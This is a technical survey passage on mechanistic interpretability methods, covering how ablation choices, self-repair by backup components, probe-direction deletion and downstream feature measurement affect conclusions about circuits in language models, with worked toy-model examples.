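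The choice of output measure also affected which heads were found. The IOI circuit contains heads that make the right answer less likely. After a swap, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and a search based on probability missed one of these heads. The logit difference has no such floor, and a search using it found the head. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted model favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit, which raises the logit difference and looks like a partial recovery.

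Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, extended the comparison to whole circuits. They listed six choices that every ablation involves: how finely to divide the model, whether to change components, edges or whole paths, what replacement value to use, at which tokens, in which direction, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. Seven well-known studies had each used a different combination. The IOI circuit had a published faithfulness of 87%, based on mean ablation of heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which is closer to how Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit typically gave the correct name a larger lead than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

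Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so these differences are not just measurement error. They tested a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods recovered it perfectly.

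Newer results show the same dependence. Mueller and colleagues used a fast approximation to patching to find IOI circuits in GPT-2, and scored each by its distance from perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes. Circuits found with patches from a chosen prompt scored 0.03 (lower is better), while those found with mean and optimal ablation scored 0.28 and 0.29. But the evaluation also used patches from a chosen prompt, which favours circuits found that way. Their benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit, so methods can be scored on whether they find the true edges. On that model, patching scored 0.73, below mean ablation at 0.78 and optimal ablation at 0.77 (higher is better). These differences are small, but they give no reason to think that patching identifies the true circuit more accurately.

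Patching also can't detect a part of the circuit that is essential but has the same activation on both prompts of a pair. For this reason, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation. In its early experiments, patching made good scores easier to reach but produced less satisfying circuits.

A circuit that works under patching can fail completely under mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing Python documentation that work when patches from a corrupted prompt replace everything outside them. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Sensitivity to the choice of method seems to grow with the share of the model replaced.

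The circuit found also depends on the search method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two fast approximations to the same tasks and models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (1 would mean identical), whereas the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Low scores on single prompts may reveal less about a circuit than Miller and colleagues feared. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), these scores typically arise from how the metric combines with the distribution of edge scores, not from missing edges. That would explain some of the outliers, but not the differences between kinds of ablation.

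A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which ablation and metric produced it. For a claim about stages, the replacement values are best chosen to match the contrast in the claim. For example, a test of whether the word features in the acronym prompt determine the acronym's letters should patch in features from a prompt with different words, because setting the features to zero also removes the information that the prompt contained any words.

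### States the model never reaches

An intervention can put a model into a state that no prompt produces, and the model's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when every number in a patch comes from a real run. Suppose that a model's activations for some class of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other creates the point (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Larger interventions carry a greater risk of this, and Grant and colleagues note that some experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiplied features by up to 15.

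Such a state can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. Real A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and real B inputs activate none. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to each of two B inputs, a common way to turn one class into another, and the network classified both as A. For one of them, however, the sum was positive only because of the third unit, which no real input activates. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the patch had reproduced the normal route to A. When the researchers moved the patched activations back into the range of real A inputs, the effect disappeared.

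Zhang and Nanda found signs of the same problem in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, heads called name movers copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, they gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After the names were swapped, they behaved normally and attended to the other name, but after random noise they gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

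Defenders of these methods can reply that an unusual state isn't always harmful. If the next layer's weights ignore the direction in which a patch is unusual, the layer computes exactly what it would have computed anyway. Grant and colleagues accept this and add that the harm depends on the claim being made. In their network, the patch does cause output A, but this doesn't show how real A inputs lead to A. They recommend reporting how far the patched activations lie from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts, since a patch that seems harmless in one context can change the answer in another. Keeping patches close to natural activations also helps, but it can't guarantee that silent units stay inactive.

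The objection is therefore strongest against random noise and large negative multiples, and weaker against swaps between similar prompts. If an effect appears only when we set a feature to −8 times its value, and not when we give it a value from another prompt, the effect is weak evidence about the model's normal computation.

### Information that survives in other directions

The opposite worry is that an intervention changes too little. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from a model's activations. To test whether the model uses that quantity, researchers often delete the direction w that the probe reads, replacing each activation vector h with

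h′ = h − (h·w)w

where w has length 1, and then measure the model's accuracy. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, objects that this deletes a direction but not the information. Suppose that h = (y, y), so that the model stores a quantity y twice, and the probe reads the first coordinate. The deletion leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate, and so can the rest of the model.

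To check this, Jiang trained five kinds of small network, including transformers, on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Four training runs per combination gave 60 cases. In 58 of them, a new probe trained after the deletion came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

Jiang then deleted directions one after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe did better than chance or he had deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions. As a control, he deleted the same number of random directions. On the odd-number and permutation tasks, deleting the larger set removed between 78% and 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. In the tenth, the loss averaged 46%, and one training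 run lost nothing even though a new probe was close to chance. Deleting only one direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy on these tasks, which by itself might suggest that the models did not use the quantity.

The evidence is less clear elsewhere. On the bracket task, the deletions always reached the limit of 100 directions, and removing that many random directions also did great damage. With 32 directions removed, the transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% when the directions were random. On the odd-number task, two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random directions. But only 4 of the 16 runs with pretrained models reached chance before the deletions stopped, so some of the information remained in the other 12. The method also does not remove information that only a nonlinear probe could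 read.

Despite these results, single-direction ablation can show that a model depends on a direction. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, so the models did depend on it. It is a mistake to draw the same conclusion about the quantity that the direction carries. In the toy model, a and u both carry the value of x. Setting a to 0 tests what a contributes, but x is still available from u, so the test can't show whether the model needs x.

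### What a change in the output leaves undecided

Even if an ablation avoids all these problems, a change in the output shows only that A matters, not what A does. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit with one search method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, so a large drop could mean that a component is important to the model in general. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied so much between examples that they hardly described the task as a whole.

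A change in the output also doesn't show which stage receives A's output. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast two arrangements. In one, A affects the output through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the result. Ordinary patching of one component at a time can't distinguish the two.

In the toy model, changing a cannot resolve the ambiguity. Consider a modified version that keeps a = x and u = x, but in which b copies x instead of a, and the output is y = 2.5a + u + au. Stage A no longer feeds stage B, and B no longer affects the output. Yet the output is the same as in the original model for every prompt and every value that a researcher could give to a.

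## Backup components and self-repair after ablation

Removing a component may hardly change the output even though the component contributes to it in the intact model. This happens when later components compensate for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The best-known case is in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

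Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main steps are these:

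1. At the second "Mary", several heads respond to the repetition and add the position of the first "Mary" to the residual stream.
2. The S-Inhibition heads (S for the subject, Mary) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that the next group of heads gives to "Mary".
3. The three Name Mover heads therefore attend mostly to "John" and copy that name to the output.

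The circuit also includes two Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

To check for duplicates, Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, using mean ablation over sentences that contained three different names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that directly affected the output and found others that now supplied the name. They called the eight strongest Backup Name Movers. In the intact model, four of these had behaved much like Name Movers, and two had copied both names equally.

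A faithfulness score can miss backup heads. A simpler circuit without the backups and the Negative Name Movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when a researcher removes the same heads from both. The simpler circuit fails this test because, unlike the full model, it performs poorly without the Name Movers. Even the 26-head circuit fails for some sets of heads that the researchers found by deliberate search, where the gap between circuit and model was as large as 87% of the original logit difference.

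### A backup in the toy model

We can give the toy model a backup too by adding c = 2 max(0, u − b) to the output y. In the clean run, u and b are both 1, so c is 0 and the output is still 4.5.

| Removed from the clean run | b | c | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| b and c | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Before the model had a backup, removing b lowered the output by 3. Now removing b lowers it by 1, even though b contributes exactly as much to the clean output as before. Removing c alone doesn't change the output, but removing both b and c lowers it by 3. Someone who ablated one component at a time would wrongly conclude that b matters little and c not at all. Stage A also looks less important, because removing a now lowers the output by 1.5 instead of 3.5.

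### How much models repair

In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* extended the finding from heads to whole layers. McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts and calculated each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's answer. Removing a layer should lower the logit by at least that contribution, since later layers lose its output as well. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

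These changes were of two kinds. Some attention layers raised the answer's logit more than before. For instance, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the answer's logit, also lowered it less. MLPs accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was deeper, and for almost all of it when the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32.

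McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a component x that normally equals the input u. The output is x + f, where f is the response of a later component. If f = −x, the later component cancels x, and the output is 0 whether or not x is ablated. If f is normally 0 but becomes u when x is ablated, the later component replaces x, and the output is u either way. Ablating x doesn't change the output in either case, but x contributes to the intact model's output only in the second.

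The 2023 study also found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards robustness. This weakened Wang and colleagues' early suspicion that dropout causes self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined

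self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For b in the toy model, it is −1 − (−3) = 2, which is the value c takes on. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

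Part of the repair, possibly 30%, involved no later head or neuron. It came from normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the final residual stream, so the model divides it by a smaller number, S′ instead of S, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5. Another part of the self-repair came from small groups of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components add, with different neurons involved on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

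### Finding backups

Researchers can find a backup by removing the main component first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, score each candidate by how much its own ablation effect grows once a chosen primary set has gone:

score = size of the candidate's effect without the primary set − size of its effect with the primary set present

In the toy model, with b as the primary set, the effect of removing c grows from 0 to 2, and the effect of removing u grows from 2 to 3 because u is an input to c. Gong and colleagues use squared effects, which would give u a higher score (9 − 4 = 5) than c (4 − 0 = 4). A component can therefore score high because it provides input to a backup, even if it isn't a backup itself.

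They tested the method on the IOI circuit. Removing the three Name Movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that the score's accuracy didn't just reflect the amount of damage, they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths that did about as much damage. The accuracy then fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

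This test favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the Name Movers and looking for heads with a large effect. A freezing test gives more independent evidence. Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers but held the eight top-scoring heads at their values from the intact model, so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen and 0.57 when the eight known backups were frozen. The top-scoring heads therefore account for much of the repair, apparently including some that the original list missed.

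Results beyond this circuit are weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the top-scoring heads to a circuit for repeated text worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. The method also requires a researcher to name the primary set in advance.

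*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares backup components to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the break, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the break does depend on Suzy's throw. The equivalent for a network is to patch a component while pinning some later components at their clean values. In the toy model, removing b while pinning c at 0 has the full effect of 3.

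On the IOI circuit, ordinary patching gave the backups a score of 0.74 and the Name Movers only 0.14. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over different choices of pinned heads, the Name Movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. But pinning also blocks legitimate routes. If we remove a and pin everything after it, the loss is only 0.5, because b can no longer pass on the change. The researchers also built a general search method on pinning, and these blocked routes may help explain why pinning every eligible head gave worse circuits in GPT-2 and Llama. With one fixed configuration per model, the method was about as good as patching heads one at a time. Removing its circuits scored 0.65 on average, against 0.64 for patching. Pinning is more useful for testing a suspected backup than as a default setting.

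### Components that already pushed the other way

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some later components, which they call counterweights, oppose an earlier component all the time. Removing the earlier component ends this opposition, so on their account much apparent repair isn't a response to damage.

A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the earlier component by degrees. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set such a neuron to

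a(λ) = m + λ (a₁ − a₂)/2

where a₁ is its value on the current statement, a₂ its value on the partner statement and m the average of the two. The dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the neuron has its partner's value. At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or other direction contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

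A counterweight has a negative slope γ, so it contributes more as the earlier signal weakens. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the line for true statements was −0.33 − 0.73λ. This neuron lowered the correct answer's lead by about 1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1) and raised it by about 0.40 when the earlier neurons were set to their partner values (λ = −1). An ordinary ablation study would count this change as repair.

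Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 pushed against the earlier signal (counterweights) and 16 pushed the same way. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variation depending on the model. Smooth curves predicted these results better, so the response is approximately linear.

Differences in dose could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because replacing a component with zero or an average gives a different dose on each prompt. Mean ablation of one Name Mover in GPT-2 corresponded to λ = 0 for the median pair of IOI prompts. For 40% of pairs, though, it corresponded to a λ outside the range from −1 to 1, and the straight line doesn't hold reliably outside that range.

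Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, changing two of the Name Movers. Of the ten later-layer heads they examined, seven followed a straight line with a negative slope, and five of those were Backup Name Movers. A Negative Name Mover had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the steepest for a backup was −0.13. The test was small, and some classifications changed when the researchers left out the measurement from the intact model.

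Opposition between components seems to be common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite). The pattern developed during pretraining. It was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI backups found in that model.

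### Telling a backup from a counterweight

Any of three components would reduce the effect of removing b in the toy model from 3 to 1. The first is the backup c. The second is a counterweight k = 2(u − b), which u raises and b lowers with equal fixed weights, so their contributions cancel when b equals u. The third is a switch s, which is 2 when b is below 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The table shows their values for different settings of b, with u at 1.

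| b | Backup c | Counterweight k | Switch s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 (clean) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing any of the three from the clean run doesn't lower the output, and freezing any of them at its clean value while removing b lowers it by 3. A freezing test like that of Gong and colleagues therefore shows that a component is responsible for the repair, but not which kind of component it is. Partly removing b identifies the switch. Distinguishing the backup from the counterweight requires raising b above its clean value, because the backup then stays at 0 while the counterweight starts to lower the output. The safest way to get such a value is from a prompt on which b is naturally stronger.

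Ahmad and colleagues tested doses at and below the clean value. The straight lines they found count against a sharp switch at one common dose, but a backup like c would produce the same lines. They also averaged their results over hundreds of prompts, so the lines would look smooth even if the switch came at a different dose for each prompt.

The IOI backups fit neither description perfectly. They already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, so they were not dormant, and as a group they supported the correct name. Their negative slopes show only that they contribute more when the Name Movers contribute less. The evidence of opposition to the correct answer is much stronger for the Gemma neuron, which lowered that answer's lead before any intervention.

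A small loss means different things in the two cases. With the counterweight, raising or lowering b by one unit moves the output by only 1 in the same direction, so a loss of 1 correctly measures b's net effect. With the switch, a one-unit change in b near its clean value moves the output by 3, so the loss of 1 greatly understates b's role in the intact model.

### Another route through written reasoning

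A model can also compensate for an ablation by writing out intermediate steps. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models two sample images that shared an invented name and a pattern, such as small-large-small. The models then had to choose which of two new images the name also applied to. One showed new objects in the same pattern, and the other showed familiar objects in a different pattern.

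Gemma-4-26B chose the matching pattern every time. The researchers used activation patching to find the three heads that most supported this choice, then set them to zero. When the model had to answer directly, it then chose the pattern 50% of the time, which is chance. With the heads still at zero, it chose the pattern 100% of the time if it reasoned in writing first. Each figure comes from 60 judgements.

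This differs from the repair in GPT-2, where later layers compensate while computing the same token. Here the model generates many tokens before it answers, and each one becomes input for the next. The recovery also shows that zeroing the heads did not destroy the information about the pattern. The ablation therefore supports only the claim that the three heads are necessary for the model's direct answers, not for its ability to recognise the pattern. Minegishi and colleagues did not identify the components the model uses when it writes before answering.

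## Measuring the next stage: does changing A change B?

If we change a and measure only the output, we can't distinguish the original toy model from the modified version, in which b copies the input x. We can distinguish them by also measuring b, because setting a to 0 makes b fall from 1 to 0 in the original but leaves it at 1 in the modified version.

Downstream measurement means intervening on A and recording B's activation along with the output. The effect of A on B is B's activation in the normal run minus its activation after the intervention, and researchers often divide this by the normal value. Self-repair tends to affect this measurement less than it affects the output. In the toy model with a backup, removing *a* lowers the output by only 1.5 but lowers *b* to 0, because the backup acts after *b*.

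Not every study of circuits takes this measurement. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, build attribution graphs for an image generator but judge their interventions by the final image. Others read the later feature but ignore the direction of the change. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) removes one feature's contribution to an MLP's output and calculates

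effect = (mean target activation before − mean after) / standard deviation of the target

It counts a link as validated if the effect is at least 2 in either direction. This suits its question of whether the geometry of features can locate strong interactions. The same criterion would not be enough to show that A promotes B, since a feature that suppresses B would also pass.

An effect on B also means little if A affects very many features. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He set each of 4,065 features in layer 5 to zero and measured the features in layers 6, 11 and 17. The average feature clearly affected 343 later features, and one affected 2,138. Half of these effects were in layer 6 and only 18% in layer 17. A researcher who finds the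 expected effect on B therefore also needs to check some features that A should not affect.

### Changing a feature that contributes to many layers

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to many layers, so changing it at a single layer removes only part of its contribution. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice.

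Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the MLP output of layer 2 and 1 to that of layer 3, a total of 2. Suppose also that in the original model, the layer 3 MLP outputs its 1 only because it receives the 1 from layer 2. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 then already lowers layer 3's output from 1 to 0, and subtracting the feature's contribution to layer 3 as well lowers it to −1. The total falls by 3, although the feature contributed only 2.

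Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher takes the MLP outputs from the normal run, subtracts the feature's contribution from each output in a chosen range of layers, and holds those outputs at the resulting values. In the example, both outputs become 0 and the total changes by 2, as it should. After the last layer of the range, the model computes as usual.

The drawback is that the MLPs inside the range can't respond to the intervention. If the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the intervention changes a feature in layer 3, the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5 won't reflect that change. A longer range removes more of the feature's own contributions but also blocks more of the stages through which it acts. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through features for saying "A", "DA" and "DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. The graph therefore predicts that the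 effect of suppressing "Analytics" on the answer will level off before the range reaches layer 13, then shrink as the range extends over those later features.

Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range layer by layer, so each can respond to earlier changes, including the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks. However, it calculates them with the transcoder's features, so within the range it tests the replacement model rather than the original. Errors also build up because the method repeatedly converts activations into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges. They also keep attention patterns at their normal values, so their tests can't detect whether A affects B by changing where heads attend.

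### Effects that the test almost guarantees

Ameisen and colleagues note that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen. Suppose B's input before the threshold is 5, and the edge from A supplies 3 of that. If a researcher sets A to 0 and holds everything between A and B fixed, B's input becomes 2. The experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as guaranteed when the patching range ends at B's own layer.

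This is a problem because the transcoder calculates B's activation from the residual stream, and it may have learned a feature with no counterpart in the model, like the feature for a whole list in Olah's small network. Suppressing A would lower that feature's activation just as reliably as if it had a counterpart. The experiment tests the original model's MLPs only when the change has to continue beyond B.

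In a graph where A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's logit, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically. The informative predictions are therefore that C and the logit will also fall. C is a good test only if A's direct edge to it is weak or absent, because otherwise part of C's fall is also automatic.

In the acronym example, suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, which was nearly certain to happen. Ameisen and colleagues also found that suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA". This result is more informative because the graph places letter features between the word features and the "DA" features.

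A graph can also predict that an effect will be small. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and its graph shows one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from Jordan's name. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly affected the answer but had comparatively little effect on the other path's features. This supports the claim that the paths run in parallel rather than one feeding into the other. The experiment was again nearly certain to confirm the absence of a direct edge, but it could have revealed a large indirect effect and did not.

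### The sum 36 + 59

The clearest example of testing several stages is an addition problem that Ameisen and colleagues gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku, "calc: 36+59=". Its graph separates the last digit of the sum from its approximate size:

- Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.
- Features for the approximate size of each number feed other lookup features, which feed a feature for sums near 92.

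Both paths then feed features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

The researchers set each group of features to −1 times its normal value. Suppressing the "6" features lowered the lookup feature for 6 and 9, which was almost inevitable. It also lowered the later features for sums ending in 5 and in 95, while the feature for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size lowered the later features for size but did not affect the last-digit path. An intervention that simply damaged the model would probably have disrupted both paths, so the two results together are good evidence that the paths are separate.

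The answers are harder to interpret, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into numerical patterns in them. With the "6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. Taking the 8 from 9 + 9 = 18 and the tens digit from the other path would explain that answer, but not the result of suppressing the "9" features. The same reasoning then predicts 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

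Both answers fit the broader prediction that the last digit should be wrong and the tens digit right, but the graph doesn't predict which wrong digit will appear. Features with negative activations give the later layers an input that no real sum produces, so there is no reason to expect the result to be the answer to a different sum.

### How often graphs predict the next stage

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in each later feature, relative to its normal activation. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores for the same pairs of features. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence score but no measured effect, or the reverse.

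The comparison used absolute values because influence has no sign, so a feature that rose when the graph implied it would fall could still count as agreement. The correlation also combines pairs with a direct edge, for which agreement is nearly automatic, with pairs linked only by chains. The researchers separately measured how much each ablation changed the model's output probabilities, and influence predicted the change better than direct edges alone did. This is evidence that the chains matter, since including them should not have helped if they were artefacts of the transcoder.

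A stricter test is to make the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compare all the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 means that 64% of the squared size of the real change lies along the predicted direction. Agreement worsened with every further layer. The predicted direction deteriorated gradually, while the predicted size could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors arise because the replacement model doesn't recalculate normalisation. A graph is therefore a fair guide to effects a few layers after A, but a poor guide to effects many layers later.

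Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, tested edges between features that each describe a whole message in a conversation rather than a single token. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's average activation over a message, at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Using these features makes graphs of long conversations much smaller. An edge can link features of the same message or of different messages.

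To test an edge, the researchers added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of its message. They then measured the change in the target feature's input before its threshold was applied. They did this for the 40 strongest edges in each graph, across 300 conversations and three types of feature, for 36,000 interventions in total. The change had the same sign as the edge almost every time, and in at least 95% of cases in every graph.

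The edges' sizes agreed less well with the sizes of the effects. Correlations were weaker for the averaged features than for ordinary per-token ones, and they fell as conversations grew longer. Der and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations for averaged features to the detail that averaging discards, and the drop in longer conversations to effects that a linear approximation omits.

The design of the test may also weaken the correlation. An edge's weight includes the activation of its source, but the test changes every source by the same amount. Suppose two features have the same effect on a target per unit of activation, but one has an activation of 4 and the other of 1. Their edge weights differ by a factor of four, but their measured effects are the same. Even perfectly accurate edge weights would therefore correlate imperfectly with the measured effects.

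Der and colleagues checked signs, which the 0.72 doesn't measure. But unlike Ameisen and colleagues, who included weak links, they tested only the strongest edges, so their test can't reveal effects that a graph missed. They also stopped measuring at the target feature, so their interventions show that A affects B but not that the change in B affects the model's reply.

### What strong interventions and chosen layers cost

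The case studies of Ameisen and colleagues look more successful than you would expect from their statistics, perhaps partly because of the tests they used. They usually set whole groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values and chose the end of the patching range that had the largest effect on the answer. They call this degree of validation "very coarse".

Setting a feature to a negative multiple of its activation exaggerates its effect. In the toy model, setting a to −5 lowers the output by 21, six times the drop from setting it to 0.

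The acronym example shows why researchers resort to this. Suppressing the group for saying "A" at −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but suppressing it at −5 had a clear effect. This group contained a single feature, compared with six in the group for saying "D", and acted on the answer through a later group. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that a stronger push makes up for the missing part. But we would also expect a clear effect only at −5 if the feature contributed very little on this prompt.

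Choosing the layer with the largest effect can also make unrelated features look important, because they too have a layer at which they happen to matter most. A fair comparison would run the same search on a control group of unrelated features, or fix the range in advance. Effect sizes are also hard to compare when each group has its own range. Since the researchers chose the range by its effect on the answer, a large change in the answer is weaker evidence than it looks. They didn't select for the pattern of effects across the other groups, such as the separation of the two paths in the addition problem, so evidence from that pattern is less affected by this choice.

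### A two-stage circuit for detecting injected concepts

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a circuit with two stages and tests several of its links by intervention. The researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62. They told the model they would do this on half of the trials and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injected thought on about 38% of trials with an injection and on none of the trials without one.

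According to the researchers, a small group of features in the model's later layers, called gates, makes it answer "No" by default. An injection activates features called evidence carriers in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. The carriers are stage A and the gates are stage B. The researchers ablated a feature by setting it to the value it would have had without an injection. Ablating the gates this way makes them more active, because the injection had suppressed them.

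They first looked for layers that affected detection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. Ablating whole attention layers had little effect.

To find the gates, the researchers selected the 200 features whose direct contributions most favoured "No" over "Yes". Ablating them on trials with an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving them their suppressed values on trials without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Suppressing the gates is therefore necessary for most of the detection and sufficient for some of it. The same experiments on the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had almost no effect, so a large direct contribution to the answer is evidently not enough to make a feature matter for detection.

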